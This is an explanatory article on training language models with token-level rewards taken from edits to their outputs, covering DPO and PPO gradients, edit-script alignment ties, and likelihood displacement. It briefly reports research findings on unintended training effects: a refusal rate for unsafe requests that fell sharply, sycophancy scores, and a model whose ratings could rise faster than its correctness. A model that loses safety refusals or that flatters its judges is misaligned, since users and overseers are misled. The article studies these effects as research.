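# Token-level and span-level rewards derived from edits to model outputs

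## From one score per response to credit for each word

Token-level and span-level rewards derived from edits are training signals for language models. They come from comparing a model's response with a version that a person or another model has corrected. Several training methods penalize the words the editor removed and reward the words the editor added. More common methods give the response a single score that applies to all its words.

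Blaming the changed words makes sense if editors change text where the errors are. But they also adjust sentences that were fine until something earlier changed, and replace wordings they dislike.

### How a language model learns from a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the choice joins the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

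$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example responses and raises the log-probability of each token in them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update and contrasts it with later stages of training, which work on whole responses. Fine-tuning treats every token as worth copying, so it cannot mark a response as bad.

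To train a reward model, developers ask annotators to pick the better of two responses to a prompt $x$, which gives a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, usually computed at the last token of the response. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

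Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the language model on those scores. After the reward model scores the language model's responses, PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before choosing it. PPO also removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it leaves a narrow band around its old value, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself.

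Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly on the pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

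Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after fine-tuning, and the positive number $\beta$ controls how far the trained model can move from the reference. The function $g(x,y)$ compares how likely a response is under the trained model with how likely it is under the reference. The loss falls when $g$ increases more for the preferred response than for the rejected one.

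Written out by token, the logarithm in $g$ becomes a plain sum:

$$g(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the trained model gives the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same token.

The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives every token in a response the same weight. That weight depends on the pair of responses and grows when the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. The update raises the likelihood of the whole of $y_w$ and lowers that of the whole of $y_l$.

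### The credit assignment problem

Suppose a 200-token response contains one wrong token and gets a low score. A response with fifty wrong tokens could get the same score. A method that gives every token the same advantage will lower the probability of all 200 tokens, including the 199 that were correct. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each token contributed to the quality of the whole response.

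Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, gives a definition that is useful for judging edits. In simplified notation, the credit of the token at position $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y^{\,t\leftarrow a})-R(y^{\,t\leftarrow a'})\right]$$

where $a$ is the token the model wrote, $a'$ is an alternative drawn from some stated distribution, and $R$ is the reward. Both versions start from the same preceding text, and the same procedure writes the rest of each. A different choice of alternative, or of procedure for finishing the response, defines a different quantity.

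Giving every token equal credit can still work, because harmless tokens appear in good responses as well as bad ones, so over enough samples the undeserved penalties and rewards tend to cancel. This can be proved for the simplest reinforcement learning methods. Lambert derives the gradient of the expected reward as an expression in which the total reward multiplies the term for every token. However, equal credit adds noise, which increases with response length. Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter responses, and cites lengths of about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem, about 23,000 on average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 competition, and about 131,000 for software agents in one set-up.

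Token-level credit could reduce that noise, but it could also systematically penalize the wrong tokens, a risk that equal credit does not have. More data would not average out those errors.

PPO already departs from equal credit to some extent. It trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from each point in the response, and uses these predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token. But the reward model gives only one score, at the last token, so the value function has to learn which tokens mattered from scores for whole responses. Zhang reports that the quality of its estimates is still debated. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular successor, drops the value function. It samples several responses to a prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

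Giving every token in a response the same credit can reward wrong tokens as well as penalize correct ones. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained models to write database queries, with separate rewards for the format of the response, for a query that runs, and for the right result. In one response, the only mistake was that the query selected the wrong column. A variant of GRPO that spreads each reward evenly gave positive credit to the entire query, including the wrong column.

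### Counting edits and locating them

A corrected version of a response shows where the two texts differ, which a score does not. A reward can also discard those locations and keep only a count of the edits. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a fixed film quotation. One of their rewards used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the output into the target. Such a reward is useful because it gives partial credit for getting closer. Under an all-or-nothing reward, models that almost never produced the quotation by chance failed to learn it.

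An edit-distance reward is still one number per response. Two outputs that each differ from the target by one substitution earn the same reward wherever the substitution falls, and all the tokens in each output share that reward. Clay and colleagues note that the distance does not supply a per-token reward. Edit-based credit assignment keeps the positions of the edits. It computes a diff, the list of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original output into its correction, and uses it to label individual tokens. The labels serve either as token-level rewards, with a separate number for each token, or as weights that make some tokens count more than others in a preference loss such as DPO's.

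### An answer about the Earth's crust

An example in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on the labels. The prompt asks for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The model's response lists "oxygen, silicon, and iron", then describes oxygen and silicon in one sentence and iron in the last. That last sentence begins "Iron is vital for forming many minerals and rocks" and goes on to mention the planet's magnetic field and core. The editor replaced iron with aluminium in the opening list and rewrote the ending to say that aluminium is vital for forming many minerals, is "found in clays and feldspars", and contributes to the structure of the crust.

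A comparison that preserves as many words as possible marks eight words of the original as changed, but only one of them, "iron" in the opening list, was a factual error. Aluminium ranks third in the crust and iron fourth. The last sentence contained nothing false, since iron does form many minerals and the core consists mostly of it. Its subject had to change because the list had changed, which makes the new subject a knock-on edit. The clause about the magnetic field also had to go, because it is untrue of aluminium, but nothing required clays and feldspars in its place, and "rocks" could have stayed.

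A few more of the labels could be defended, because the question was about the crust and the remark about the core was arguably off the point even before the edit. This does not justify the label on "Iron" at the start of the last sentence. The model computes that token's probability from text that has already listed iron, so a sentence about iron should come next. Lowering the probability there pushes the model towards listing one element and explaining another.

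Under Zhang's definition, nearly all the blame clearly belongs to one token, the one in the opening list. If we put aluminium there and let the model write the rest, the sentence about iron most likely never appears. Putting aluminium only in the last sentence makes the response worse. However, the diff alone cannot separate the swaps, because the editor approved the finished text and never judged them one at a time.

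Some of the unchanged words are also wrong. In the example as Xu and colleagues print it, the sentence on silicon contains two misspellings, "minermal" and "ricks", and both remain after the correction.

Xu and colleagues state that their method assumes an edit improves the response and changes text only where the change brings it closer to human values. In their experiments, they instructed a language model, Claude-2, to edit responses with "minimal changes". A minimal edit fixes what is wrong while changing as few tokens as possible. Some of their other examples fit the assumption poorly. In an explanation of generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces imitation data and another tries to detect it, Claude-2 replaced "fake" with "artificially generated" and added a new closing sentence. The caption suggests a safety reason for replacing "fake". In an answer about machine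 learning, Claude-2 changed "two categories" to "two main categories". Most readers would probably have accepted both originals. A change to acceptable text that reflects the editor's taste is called a preferential edit.

### Two readings of an edit

On the error reading, the tokens the editor changed (the repair location) are the tokens where the response went wrong (the error location), so changed tokens deserve blame and unchanged ones do not. The more cautious repair reading treats an edit as one editor's choice among several possible repairs. That repair will often include the error, but it also includes knock-on and preferential edits. Another editor might have fixed the list of elements and deleted the last sentence.

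Neither reading is likely to hold for every editor and every kind of text. The
important factors are the proportion of changed tokens that were wrong and how much it harms training to penalize the ones that were not.

If the error reading is roughly right, training with extra weight on the changed tokens should beat training with equal weight on the same pairs of texts, whoever did the editing. The pairs must be the same because corrected responses are usually better than the originals, so a model trained on them may improve even if the placement of credit contributes nothing. Comparing edited data with ordinary preference pairs therefore can't show which reading is right. Moving the extra weight to randomly chosen tokens is a useful control but a weak test, because changed tokens should still beat random ones even if they include much besides the error. A stronger test would be to remove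 the knock-on and preferential edits from the labels and train again. This should improve the model if the repair reading is right, whereas the error reading implies that there would be little to remove.

The repair reading also predicts that a model rewarded for its editor's substitutions will pick up the editor's habits, such as writing "artificially generated" instead of "fake". Its ratings from that editor, or from a judge with similar tastes, should then rise faster than its results on an independent test of correctness.

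Annotation studies can examine the edits without training a model. In direct error marking, annotators highlight the wrong words in a text without rewriting it. If the error reading is right, these highlights should nearly match the words an editor changes. Two editors working separately should also change the same places, even if they choose different replacements, and should leave a text alone when independent judges find no fault in it. If the repair reading is right, editors should change more words than annotators highlight, and the places they change should vary with the editor and the instructions. Program code allows a stricter check, because researchers can undo each change in a fix separately and rerun the tests to see which changes the fix needed.

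## How a comparison of two texts becomes a label for each token

Training data for an edited response usually includes only the original and edited texts, with no record of the editor's steps. An algorithm has to reconstruct the changes as a diff, also called an edit script. It usually chooses the shortest script, which may not match the steps the editor took.

### Filling in the table

The Levenshtein distance counts the edits in the shortest script, and the calculation behind it also shows where they fall. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the tokens of the original and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ those of the correction. Write $D(i,j)$ for the smallest number of edits that turns the first $i$ tokens of the original into the first $j$ tokens of the correction. If $j=0$, every token has to go, so $D(i,0)=i$. For the same reason, $D(0,j)=j$. For all other cells, as *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Task-Oriented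 Dialogue Flows* (2024) sets out, there are three possible last steps:

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{delete } a_i\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{insert } b_j\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j] & \text{keep } a_i \text{ or substitute } b_j \text{ for it}\end{cases}$$

The term $[a_i\neq b_j]$ is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 otherwise. Here is the table for the list that opens the answer about the Earth's crust, with the commas left out. The rows hold the original and the columns the correction.

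| | (nothing) | oxygen | silicon | and | aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| oxygen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| silicon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| and | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| iron | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell can be reached in three ways. A step from above deletes "iron", for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. A step from the left inserts "aluminium", also for a total of 2. The diagonal step replaces "iron" with "aluminium", for a total of 0 + 1 = 1. The distance is the smallest total, 1.

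To get the labels, the program starts in that corner and walks back through the cells that supplied each minimum. A step up labels a token of the original as deleted, and a step to the left labels a token of the correction as inserted. A diagonal step labels one token in each text, as kept if they match and as substituted if they don't. In this table every step is diagonal, so the program labels "iron" and "aluminium" as substituted and every other token as kept.

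In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a training method directly on these labels. They penalize tokens in the original that the script deletes or replaces, and reward tokens in the correction that it inserts or uses as replacements.

### Equally short scripts

Only one single-edit script fits the list above, but longer edits often allow several scripts. Suppose the response had listed "oxygen, silicon, calcium, and iron" and the editor had removed calcium. The shortest scripts delete "calcium" and either the comma before it or the one after it.

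The corrected list is the same whichever comma is deleted, but the choice matters for training. The correction also has a comma after "oxygen, silicon", so the comma before "calcium" was correct. The comma after "calcium" is there only because "calcium" is. A program that works backward from the end and keeps a matching pair whenever it can will delete the comma before "calcium", and a penalty based on that edit script will fall on a correct token.

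An alignment can also count a whole word as an error when both texts contain it. *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) compares the sentence "some things are worth noting" with a faulty transcript, "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments tie for the shortest, with five edits each. Six of them match "worth" in the two texts. The other five leave out one word of the original sentence and pair the rest with the transcript in order, so they count "worth" as an error. The fast software library used as the paper's baseline returns an arbitrary one of the shortest alignments.

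One remedy is to average over the tied alignments. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) gives the example of "string" and "align", which have ten shortest alignments. The letter "i" is kept in nine of them, "n" in four and "g" in three, so averaging would give "n" a blame of 0.6 instead of an arbitrary 0 or 1. Moe and Roald also suggest merging neighbouring edits, so that "str" becomes "al" in one step. That leaves four alignments, but the merged edit does not give a definite label to each letter inside it.

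Another remedy is to adjust the costs. *Parallel Iterative Edit Models for Local Sequence Transduction* (2019) adds 0.001 to the cost of a substitution for each character of difference in length between the two words. Its example turns "He sat, then he ran" into "He sat. Then, he ran". Pairing the comma with the full stop and "then" with "Then" costs 3, while pairing the comma with "Then" and "then" with the new comma costs 3.006, so the alignment uses the first, more sensible pairing.

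However, the example leaves out another script that also costs exactly 3. This script inserts the full stop and "Then", keeps the old comma, and deletes "then". The old comma is marked as an error under the sensible pairing but not under this script, and the adjusted costs give no basis for preferring either one.

### Words, pieces of words and characters

The examples so far mostly compare whole words, but many of a language model's tokens are subwords, or pieces of words. If an editor changes "walked" to "walks", a comparison of words marks all of "walked", while a comparison of subwords might mark only the ending. Marking only the ending is arguably fairer, since the verb itself was right.

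A program can compare two texts word by word and give each word's label to all of its pieces, or it can compare the pieces directly. The two methods give different labels. *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation* (Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) aligned machine translations with their post-edits (human corrections) piece by piece, then converted the labels back to words, marking a word as wrong if any of its pieces was wrong. The converted labels had an error of 10% compared with labels computed on words.

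Ding and colleagues combine the labels for whole words with the labels for their pieces. If the word comparison finds a word correct, all its pieces are labeled correct. If it finds the word wrong, the pieces keep their own labels as long as at least one of them is wrong; otherwise, they are all labeled wrong. Ding and colleagues used the combined labels to train models that predict translation errors. On English–German, this change in labeling alone slightly raised the models' agreement with the official labels, from 0.551 to 0.562 on the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

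Comparing texts character by character produces accidental matches. "Iron" and "aluminium" are different metals, but the shortest character-level edit script between them keeps one letter of "iron", either the "i" or the "n". A method that compares characters therefore needs a rule for how many changed letters make a token wrong.

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a method for training a Chinese-language therapy assistant, can compare texts by character, which divides Chinese text more consistently. It then maps the changed spans back to the model's tokens. Instead of using a Levenshtein table, it finds the longest run that both texts share, then repeats the search on the text to the left and right of that run. The result isn't guaranteed to be minimal, although Lai and colleagues call it a minimal edit decomposition. Moe and Roald point out that the same approach, as used in a text-recognition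 program, can miss the shortest edit script and can also produce ties.

The choice of unit matters more in some languages than in others. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) recomputed published word labels from translations and their post-edits in *INDICQE-APE*, a collection of translation data mostly for Indian languages. The Matthews correlation between the new and published labels was 0.963 across 633,988 tokens, but 0.898 for Malayalam.

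A Malayalam word expresses what English would spread over several words, and it takes 2.55 subwords on average in a widely used vocabulary, compared with about 1.4 for an English word. If any part of the word is wrong, the whole word is labelled wrong. A standard tool for splitting text into words reproduced the published word sequence for only 31% of the Malayalam sentences.

### Missing text

An inserted word exists only in the correction. If the response had said "oxygen and iron" and the editor had added silicon, the script would keep every word of the original. A method like that of Guo and colleagues would reward "silicon" in the correction and penalize no word of the original response.

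Translation researchers ran into this problem when they used post-edits to build data for quality estimation, the task of predicting where a translation is wrong without a reference translation. For a 2018 competition, described in *Shared Task: Quality Estimation*, Blain, Fernandez and colleagues (2018) added a label for each gap between words and at both ends, so a translation of $N$ words has $2N+1$ labels. A gap is labelled BAD (an error) if one or more words are missing there, and OK otherwise.

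Much of a correction can fall in these gaps. In an English–German example from *OpenKiwi* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019), four of the eight edits are insertions, which labels on words alone would miss.

The competition also labelled words in the source text. Wei, Utsuro and Nagata (2022) observe in *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* that a BAD label on a source word could mean that the translation got the word wrong or left it out. They use separate labels for replacing, inserting and deleting.

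In 2022 the organisers of WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, dropped the gap labels and instead marked the word to the right of an omission as an error. If the missing words belong at the end of the sentence, an extra token there receives the error label. Blain, Zerva and colleagues (2023) kept this convention in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*.

The convention can mark a word that someone checking a translation would consider correct. It makes more sense for training a language model, which writes from left to right, because the token after the gap is the one the model chose where the missing text should have started. In "oxygen and iron", the label falls on "and", which the model wrote instead of "silicon". This works less well for content that could have gone in several places, such as a missing warning, because the label then depends on where the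 editor chose to insert it.

Some datasets, such as the English–German and Chinese–English training data that WMT released in 2022, do not record missing words, so every gap in them appears correct.

### Moved text

The Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving words, so words that only change position can be labelled as errors. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) give an example in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. A system translated a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", and the post-edit reads "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians". The labels that came with the post-edit marked every word of the translation as an error, which Fomicheva and colleagues attribute to the lack of a move operation.

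Ties between alignments also affected the labels. Without moves, the shortest edit script for these two sentences has twelve edits, and 86 alignments achieve it. The published labels match the 66 that pair the words in order, with two insertions, and keep none of the ten words. The other 20 keep "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing" and mark only seven words as wrong.

Besides insertions, deletions and substitutions, Translation Edit Rate (TER) allows shifts, which move a run of adjacent words to another place. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines TER as the number of edits divided by the average number of words in the reference translations. A shift counts as one edit however many words it moves and however far, a choice that Snover and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

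Finding the best script with moves is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it efficiently for long texts. TER therefore uses a greedy search, which repeatedly applies the shift that most reduces the remaining edits until no shift reduces them. The moved words must exactly match the reference at their destination. The ordinary Levenshtein table then finds the remaining edits. Because a shift counts as one edit, a shift that saves only one other edit leaves the total unchanged. The search still accepts such shifts because Snover and colleagues found the resulting alignments more accurate.

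If we ignore capitalization, moving "on 20 August" to the front of the Serbian sentence counts as one edit and leaves two insertions and four substitutions, so the total falls from twelve to seven. The table below shows how much the labels depend on the comparison method. It also includes the words that at least two of the three human annotators highlighted as errors.

| Way of labelling | Words marked in the translation |
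|---|---|
| Shortest script without moves, 66 alignments | all ten |
| Shortest script without moves, 20 alignments | started, Austria, on, 20, August, in, withdrawal |
| Longest shared run first | Serbian, troops, started, pursuing, Austria, in, withdrawal |
| TER with moves | started, Austria, in, withdrawal; "on 20 August" moved |
| Majority of annotators | Austria, in, withdrawal |

With moves allowed, "started", which the editor changed to "began", is the only substituted word that most annotators accepted. A training method would still need a rule for whether to penalize moved words. Only one annotator in three highlighted "20" and "August", which suggests that moved words mostly shouldn't be penalized.

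The 2018 competition nevertheless switched off TER's shifts when computing its labels, because the organisers wanted to avoid adding noise to the annotation. A moved phrase was therefore counted as a set of deletions and insertions. Judging by the Serbian example, this adds noise too.

### What the labels leave out

Once the tokenization and a rule for breaking ties are chosen, the labels are, as Kanojia and colleagues put it, a deterministic function of the translation and its post-edit. They record where the two texts differ and which edit operation accounts for each difference, but not the reason for the change, so "started" gets the same label as "Austria".

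Many of the differences between an output and its correction can come from the choice of correction. Snover and colleagues compared 100 sentences from each of two Arabic–English systems with four existing translations, using the closest one for each sentence, and found an edit rate of 49.6%. They then asked annotators to correct the systems' output with as few edits as possible, and the rate against those corrections was 33.5%. Substitutions fell the most, from 25.8% to 14.6%, presumably because many of the substituted words had been synonyms, which a diff against an independently written answer would label as errors.

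A diff also doesn't record how severe an error is, so a misplaced comma and a reversed meaning get the same label. In the direct annotations that Blain and colleagues describe, experts highlight each error and grade its severity, and the score counts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one.

Finally, the labels don't show whether one change forced another. Fomicheva and colleagues note that, in post-editing, correcting one error may mean changing several related words. In the answer about the Earth's crust, the edit to "Iron" in the last sentence follows from the correction in the opening list, but both get the same label.

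## What the training objective does with changed and unchanged tokens

To judge whether a diff label blames the right token, we need a standard for what each token deserves. The usual one is the token's advantage, the quantity that PPO estimates for each token. Let $s_t$ be the prompt together with all the text before position $t$, and let $V(s_t)$ be the average quality of the responses the model would go on to write from there. Writing a token turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$, so its advantage is

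$$A_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

After the last token, $V$ is the quality of the finished response. This matches Zhang's definition of credit when the alternative token comes from the model itself.

### A worked example

In the answer about the Earth's crust, suppose the model writes "iron" as the third element with probability 0.6 and "aluminium" with probability 0.4, and its last sentence always describes the metal it listed. The response has a quality of 1 if the list is right and 0 if it is wrong. Just before the third element, the expected quality is 0.4. If the model writes "iron", the expected quality drops to 0, so that token has an advantage of −0.4. When the last sentence then opens with "Iron", which the diff marks as changed along with the first "iron", the expected quality is 0 before and after the word, so its advantage is 0.

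A knock-on edit can deserve some blame if the model had a chance to recover. Suppose that after listing iron, the model corrects itself in the last sentence one time in five, and that the output then has a quality of 0.5. The expected quality after the wrong list is then 0.1, and before the third element it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. If the model doesn't correct itself, the advantage is −0.36 for "iron" in the list and −0.1 for "Iron" in the last sentence.

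The advantages in a response always add up to its final quality minus the quality expected at the start, because the expected values in between cancel. Here the total is −0.4 without the chance to recover and −0.46 with it. Diff labels have no such limit, so if an editor rewrites three sentences to fit one new fact, a fixed penalty per changed token penalizes the same mistake many times.

### When a diff label equals the advantage

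The labels on the original response match the advantages up to a constant factor only if every changed token lowers the expected quality by the same amount and no unchanged token affects it. A response with a single wrong token can meet these conditions if its other tokens were either certain or no better than the alternatives.

Knock-on edits usually violate the condition on changed tokens, and so do preferential edits. If "fake" and "artificially generated" are equally good, choosing "fake" has an advantage of 0, but the diff still marks it as changed.

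Unchanged tokens can also deserve credit or blame. If the model writes "silicon" with probability 0.8 and any other second element would reduce the answer's quality to 0, then "silicon" raises the expected quality from 0.32 to 0.4. Its advantage is 0.08, but it gets no credit from the diff. An opening phrase that makes a later mistake more likely has a negative advantage, even if it is true and the editor keeps it.

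An edit is more informative than the advantage in one respect. If the model wrote "iron" 99% of the time and the editor changed it to "aluminium", the advantage of "iron" would be only −0.01, because the model had almost no chance of doing better. But the model's confidence doesn't make the mistake less serious, and the editor has supplied a word that the model almost never tries. With "aluminium" as the alternative in Zhang's definition, the credit for "iron" is −1 however confident the model was.

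### What DPO does with a lightly edited pair

Suppose we train with DPO, using the correction as the preferred response $y_w$ and the original as the rejected response $y_l$, without any diff labels. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes out the gradient, which weights all tokens equally. For one pair, the update follows the direction

$$\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

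Before the first difference, the two responses have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their terms in the two sums are identical and cancel. DPO therefore leaves "oxygen, silicon, and" out of the update without needing a diff.

At the first difference, the two versions have different tokens but the same preceding context. The model computes its probabilities from logits, one score per token. The gradient of the log-probability of token $a$ with respect to the logits is $e_a-p$, where $p$ is the vector of current probabilities and $e_a$ has a 1 for token $a$ and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting the gradient for "iron" from the one for "aluminium" cancels $p$ and leaves $e_{\text{aluminium}}-e_{\text{iron}}$, so the update raises the logit for "aluminium" and lowers the logit for "iron" by the same amount.

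After the first difference, the responses may contain the same token $c$, but it now follows different text. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities after the correction and $q$ its probabilities after the original. The difference between the gradients is

$$(e_c-p)-(e_c-q)=q-p$$

This is zero only if the earlier change did not affect the model's predictions. An unchanged token late in the response therefore still contributes to training.

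*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two responses that differ by one token in the middle. The same network produces both sets of logits, so an update for one context also affects the other. The paper's formula corresponds to the case where the two sets move together, and the log-probability of $c$ in the corrected response changes in proportion to $(e_c-p)\cdot(q-p)$.

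Suppose $c$ has probability 0.9 after the correction and 0.7 after the original, with the remaining probability on one other token. The product is −0.04, so the shared token becomes less likely in the corrected response. At the first difference, the same calculation gives "aluminium" a gain of 1.2, which thirty shared tokens like $c$ would cancel.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a longer shared ending causes a larger fall, assuming that the shared tokens fit the corrected text at least as well as the original. The sign reverses for words that fit the original better. If an editor fixed the list but forgot to delete the remark about the magnetic field, a leftover word might have probability 0.7 after the correction and 0.9 after the original. The product is then +0.12, and DPO makes the leftover word more likely.

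They tested the theory by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen and rejected responses differed only in the label, "positive" or "negative", and the test varied how much identical text followed it. The log-probability of the correct response rose only when the response was the label alone. It fell when the label was followed by "sentiment", and fell further when it was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

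### An equal weight is not an equal push

The gradient $e_a-p$ also shows how strongly an update acts on each changed token. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the absolute values of its entries sum to $2(1-p_a)$, so tokens that the model already expects contribute little. The table applies this to three changed tokens. The probabilities for the last two are illustrative. Any departure from "Iron" in the last sentence would still leave the answer wrong.

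| Changed token in the original | Probability | Advantage | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "iron" in the list | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Iron" in the last sentence | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "fake", which the editor merely disliked | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Knock-on edits may therefore do less damage than one would expect from their labels, at least at first. Once the model lists iron, it is nearly certain to write about iron, and the penalty hardly changes that probability. As training lowers the probability, though, the gradient grows and the penalty has more effect.

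Preferential edits have no such protection, because a model is often unsure which of two acceptable wordings to use, and the gradient is large when it is unsure. The same is true of a penalty computed from a diff, since it acts on the same log-probabilities. In theory, an editor's taste could therefore affect training more than corrections of real errors.

### When the correction becomes less likely

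DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two responses. Both can become less likely as long as the original falls faster. To a first approximation, Yuan and colleagues show, one update changes the log-probability of the preferred response by

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\right)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities and $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when raising one response would also raise the other. If it exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the preferred response loses probability. Shared tokens tend to increase it, so lightly edited pairs are at risk.

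According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) reports that the preferred response became less likely on pairs separated by few edits. *Smaug* proposes DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it when the preferred and dispreferred responses shared no tokens. They trained three models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. In every run, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some point. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

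In their explanation, the update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score "No" and "Never". Subtracting the vectors cancels whatever they have in common, presumably including much of the negative meaning, so what remains can point towards "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO works as intended on single-token responses, but they assumed that training changes only the network's last layer and leaves its internal states fixed. Razin and colleagues let both change, which is closer to ordinary training, and showed that displacement also happens with single-token responses. These have no unchanged tokens to mask, so masking unchanged tokens cannot fully prevent displacement.

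Razin and colleagues also doubt that edit distance is a good warning sign of displacement. They ranked pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by edit distance and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Edit distance did not predict which groups would show displacement, but a score based on the model's internal representations ranked the groups perfectly. However, UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers from different models, so this test provides little evidence about pairs that differ by a few words.

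The consequences can be serious when both responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, by their similarity score, prevented the drop. A preferential edit to a refusal would create the same kind of pair, although they did not test edited text.

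Some decline may be normal. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that if fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to produce the preferred responses, any later movement away from that model must reduce the responses' average log-probability. This doesn't fully explain the decline, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models without that initial fine-tuning.

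### Do token weights cure the problem?

A weighted loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by that token's weight, which also scales the token's gradient. *2D-DPO* (2024) shows this for whole segments in its gradient analysis. Setting the weight of every unchanged token to zero removes the term $q-p$ from the update, along with the direct cause of displacement that Yuan and colleagues describe. The probabilities of unchanged tokens can still shift, because training on the changed tokens alters the same network.

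*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a milder approach, keeping the usual DPO gradient terms for both whole responses and adding terms for the tokens in the diff. This makes the changed tokens a larger share of the update but leaves each unchanged token's original contribution in place.

Lai and colleagues tested complete masking with their therapy assistant, giving shared tokens zero weight in both responses. This lowered the assistant's score on a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from 92.31 to 87.91, and made its answers longer and more repetitive. They conclude that shared tokens anchor the context. The results may have worsened because a masked loss does not penalize an update that lowers the probability of the shared words more in the correction than in the original.

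In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) come close to testing DPO directly on small differences. They took correct structured records and made rejected versions by changing, adding or removing a few items, such as swapping a label for one the model often confused with it. Because they introduced the errors themselves, preferential edits could not be the problem.

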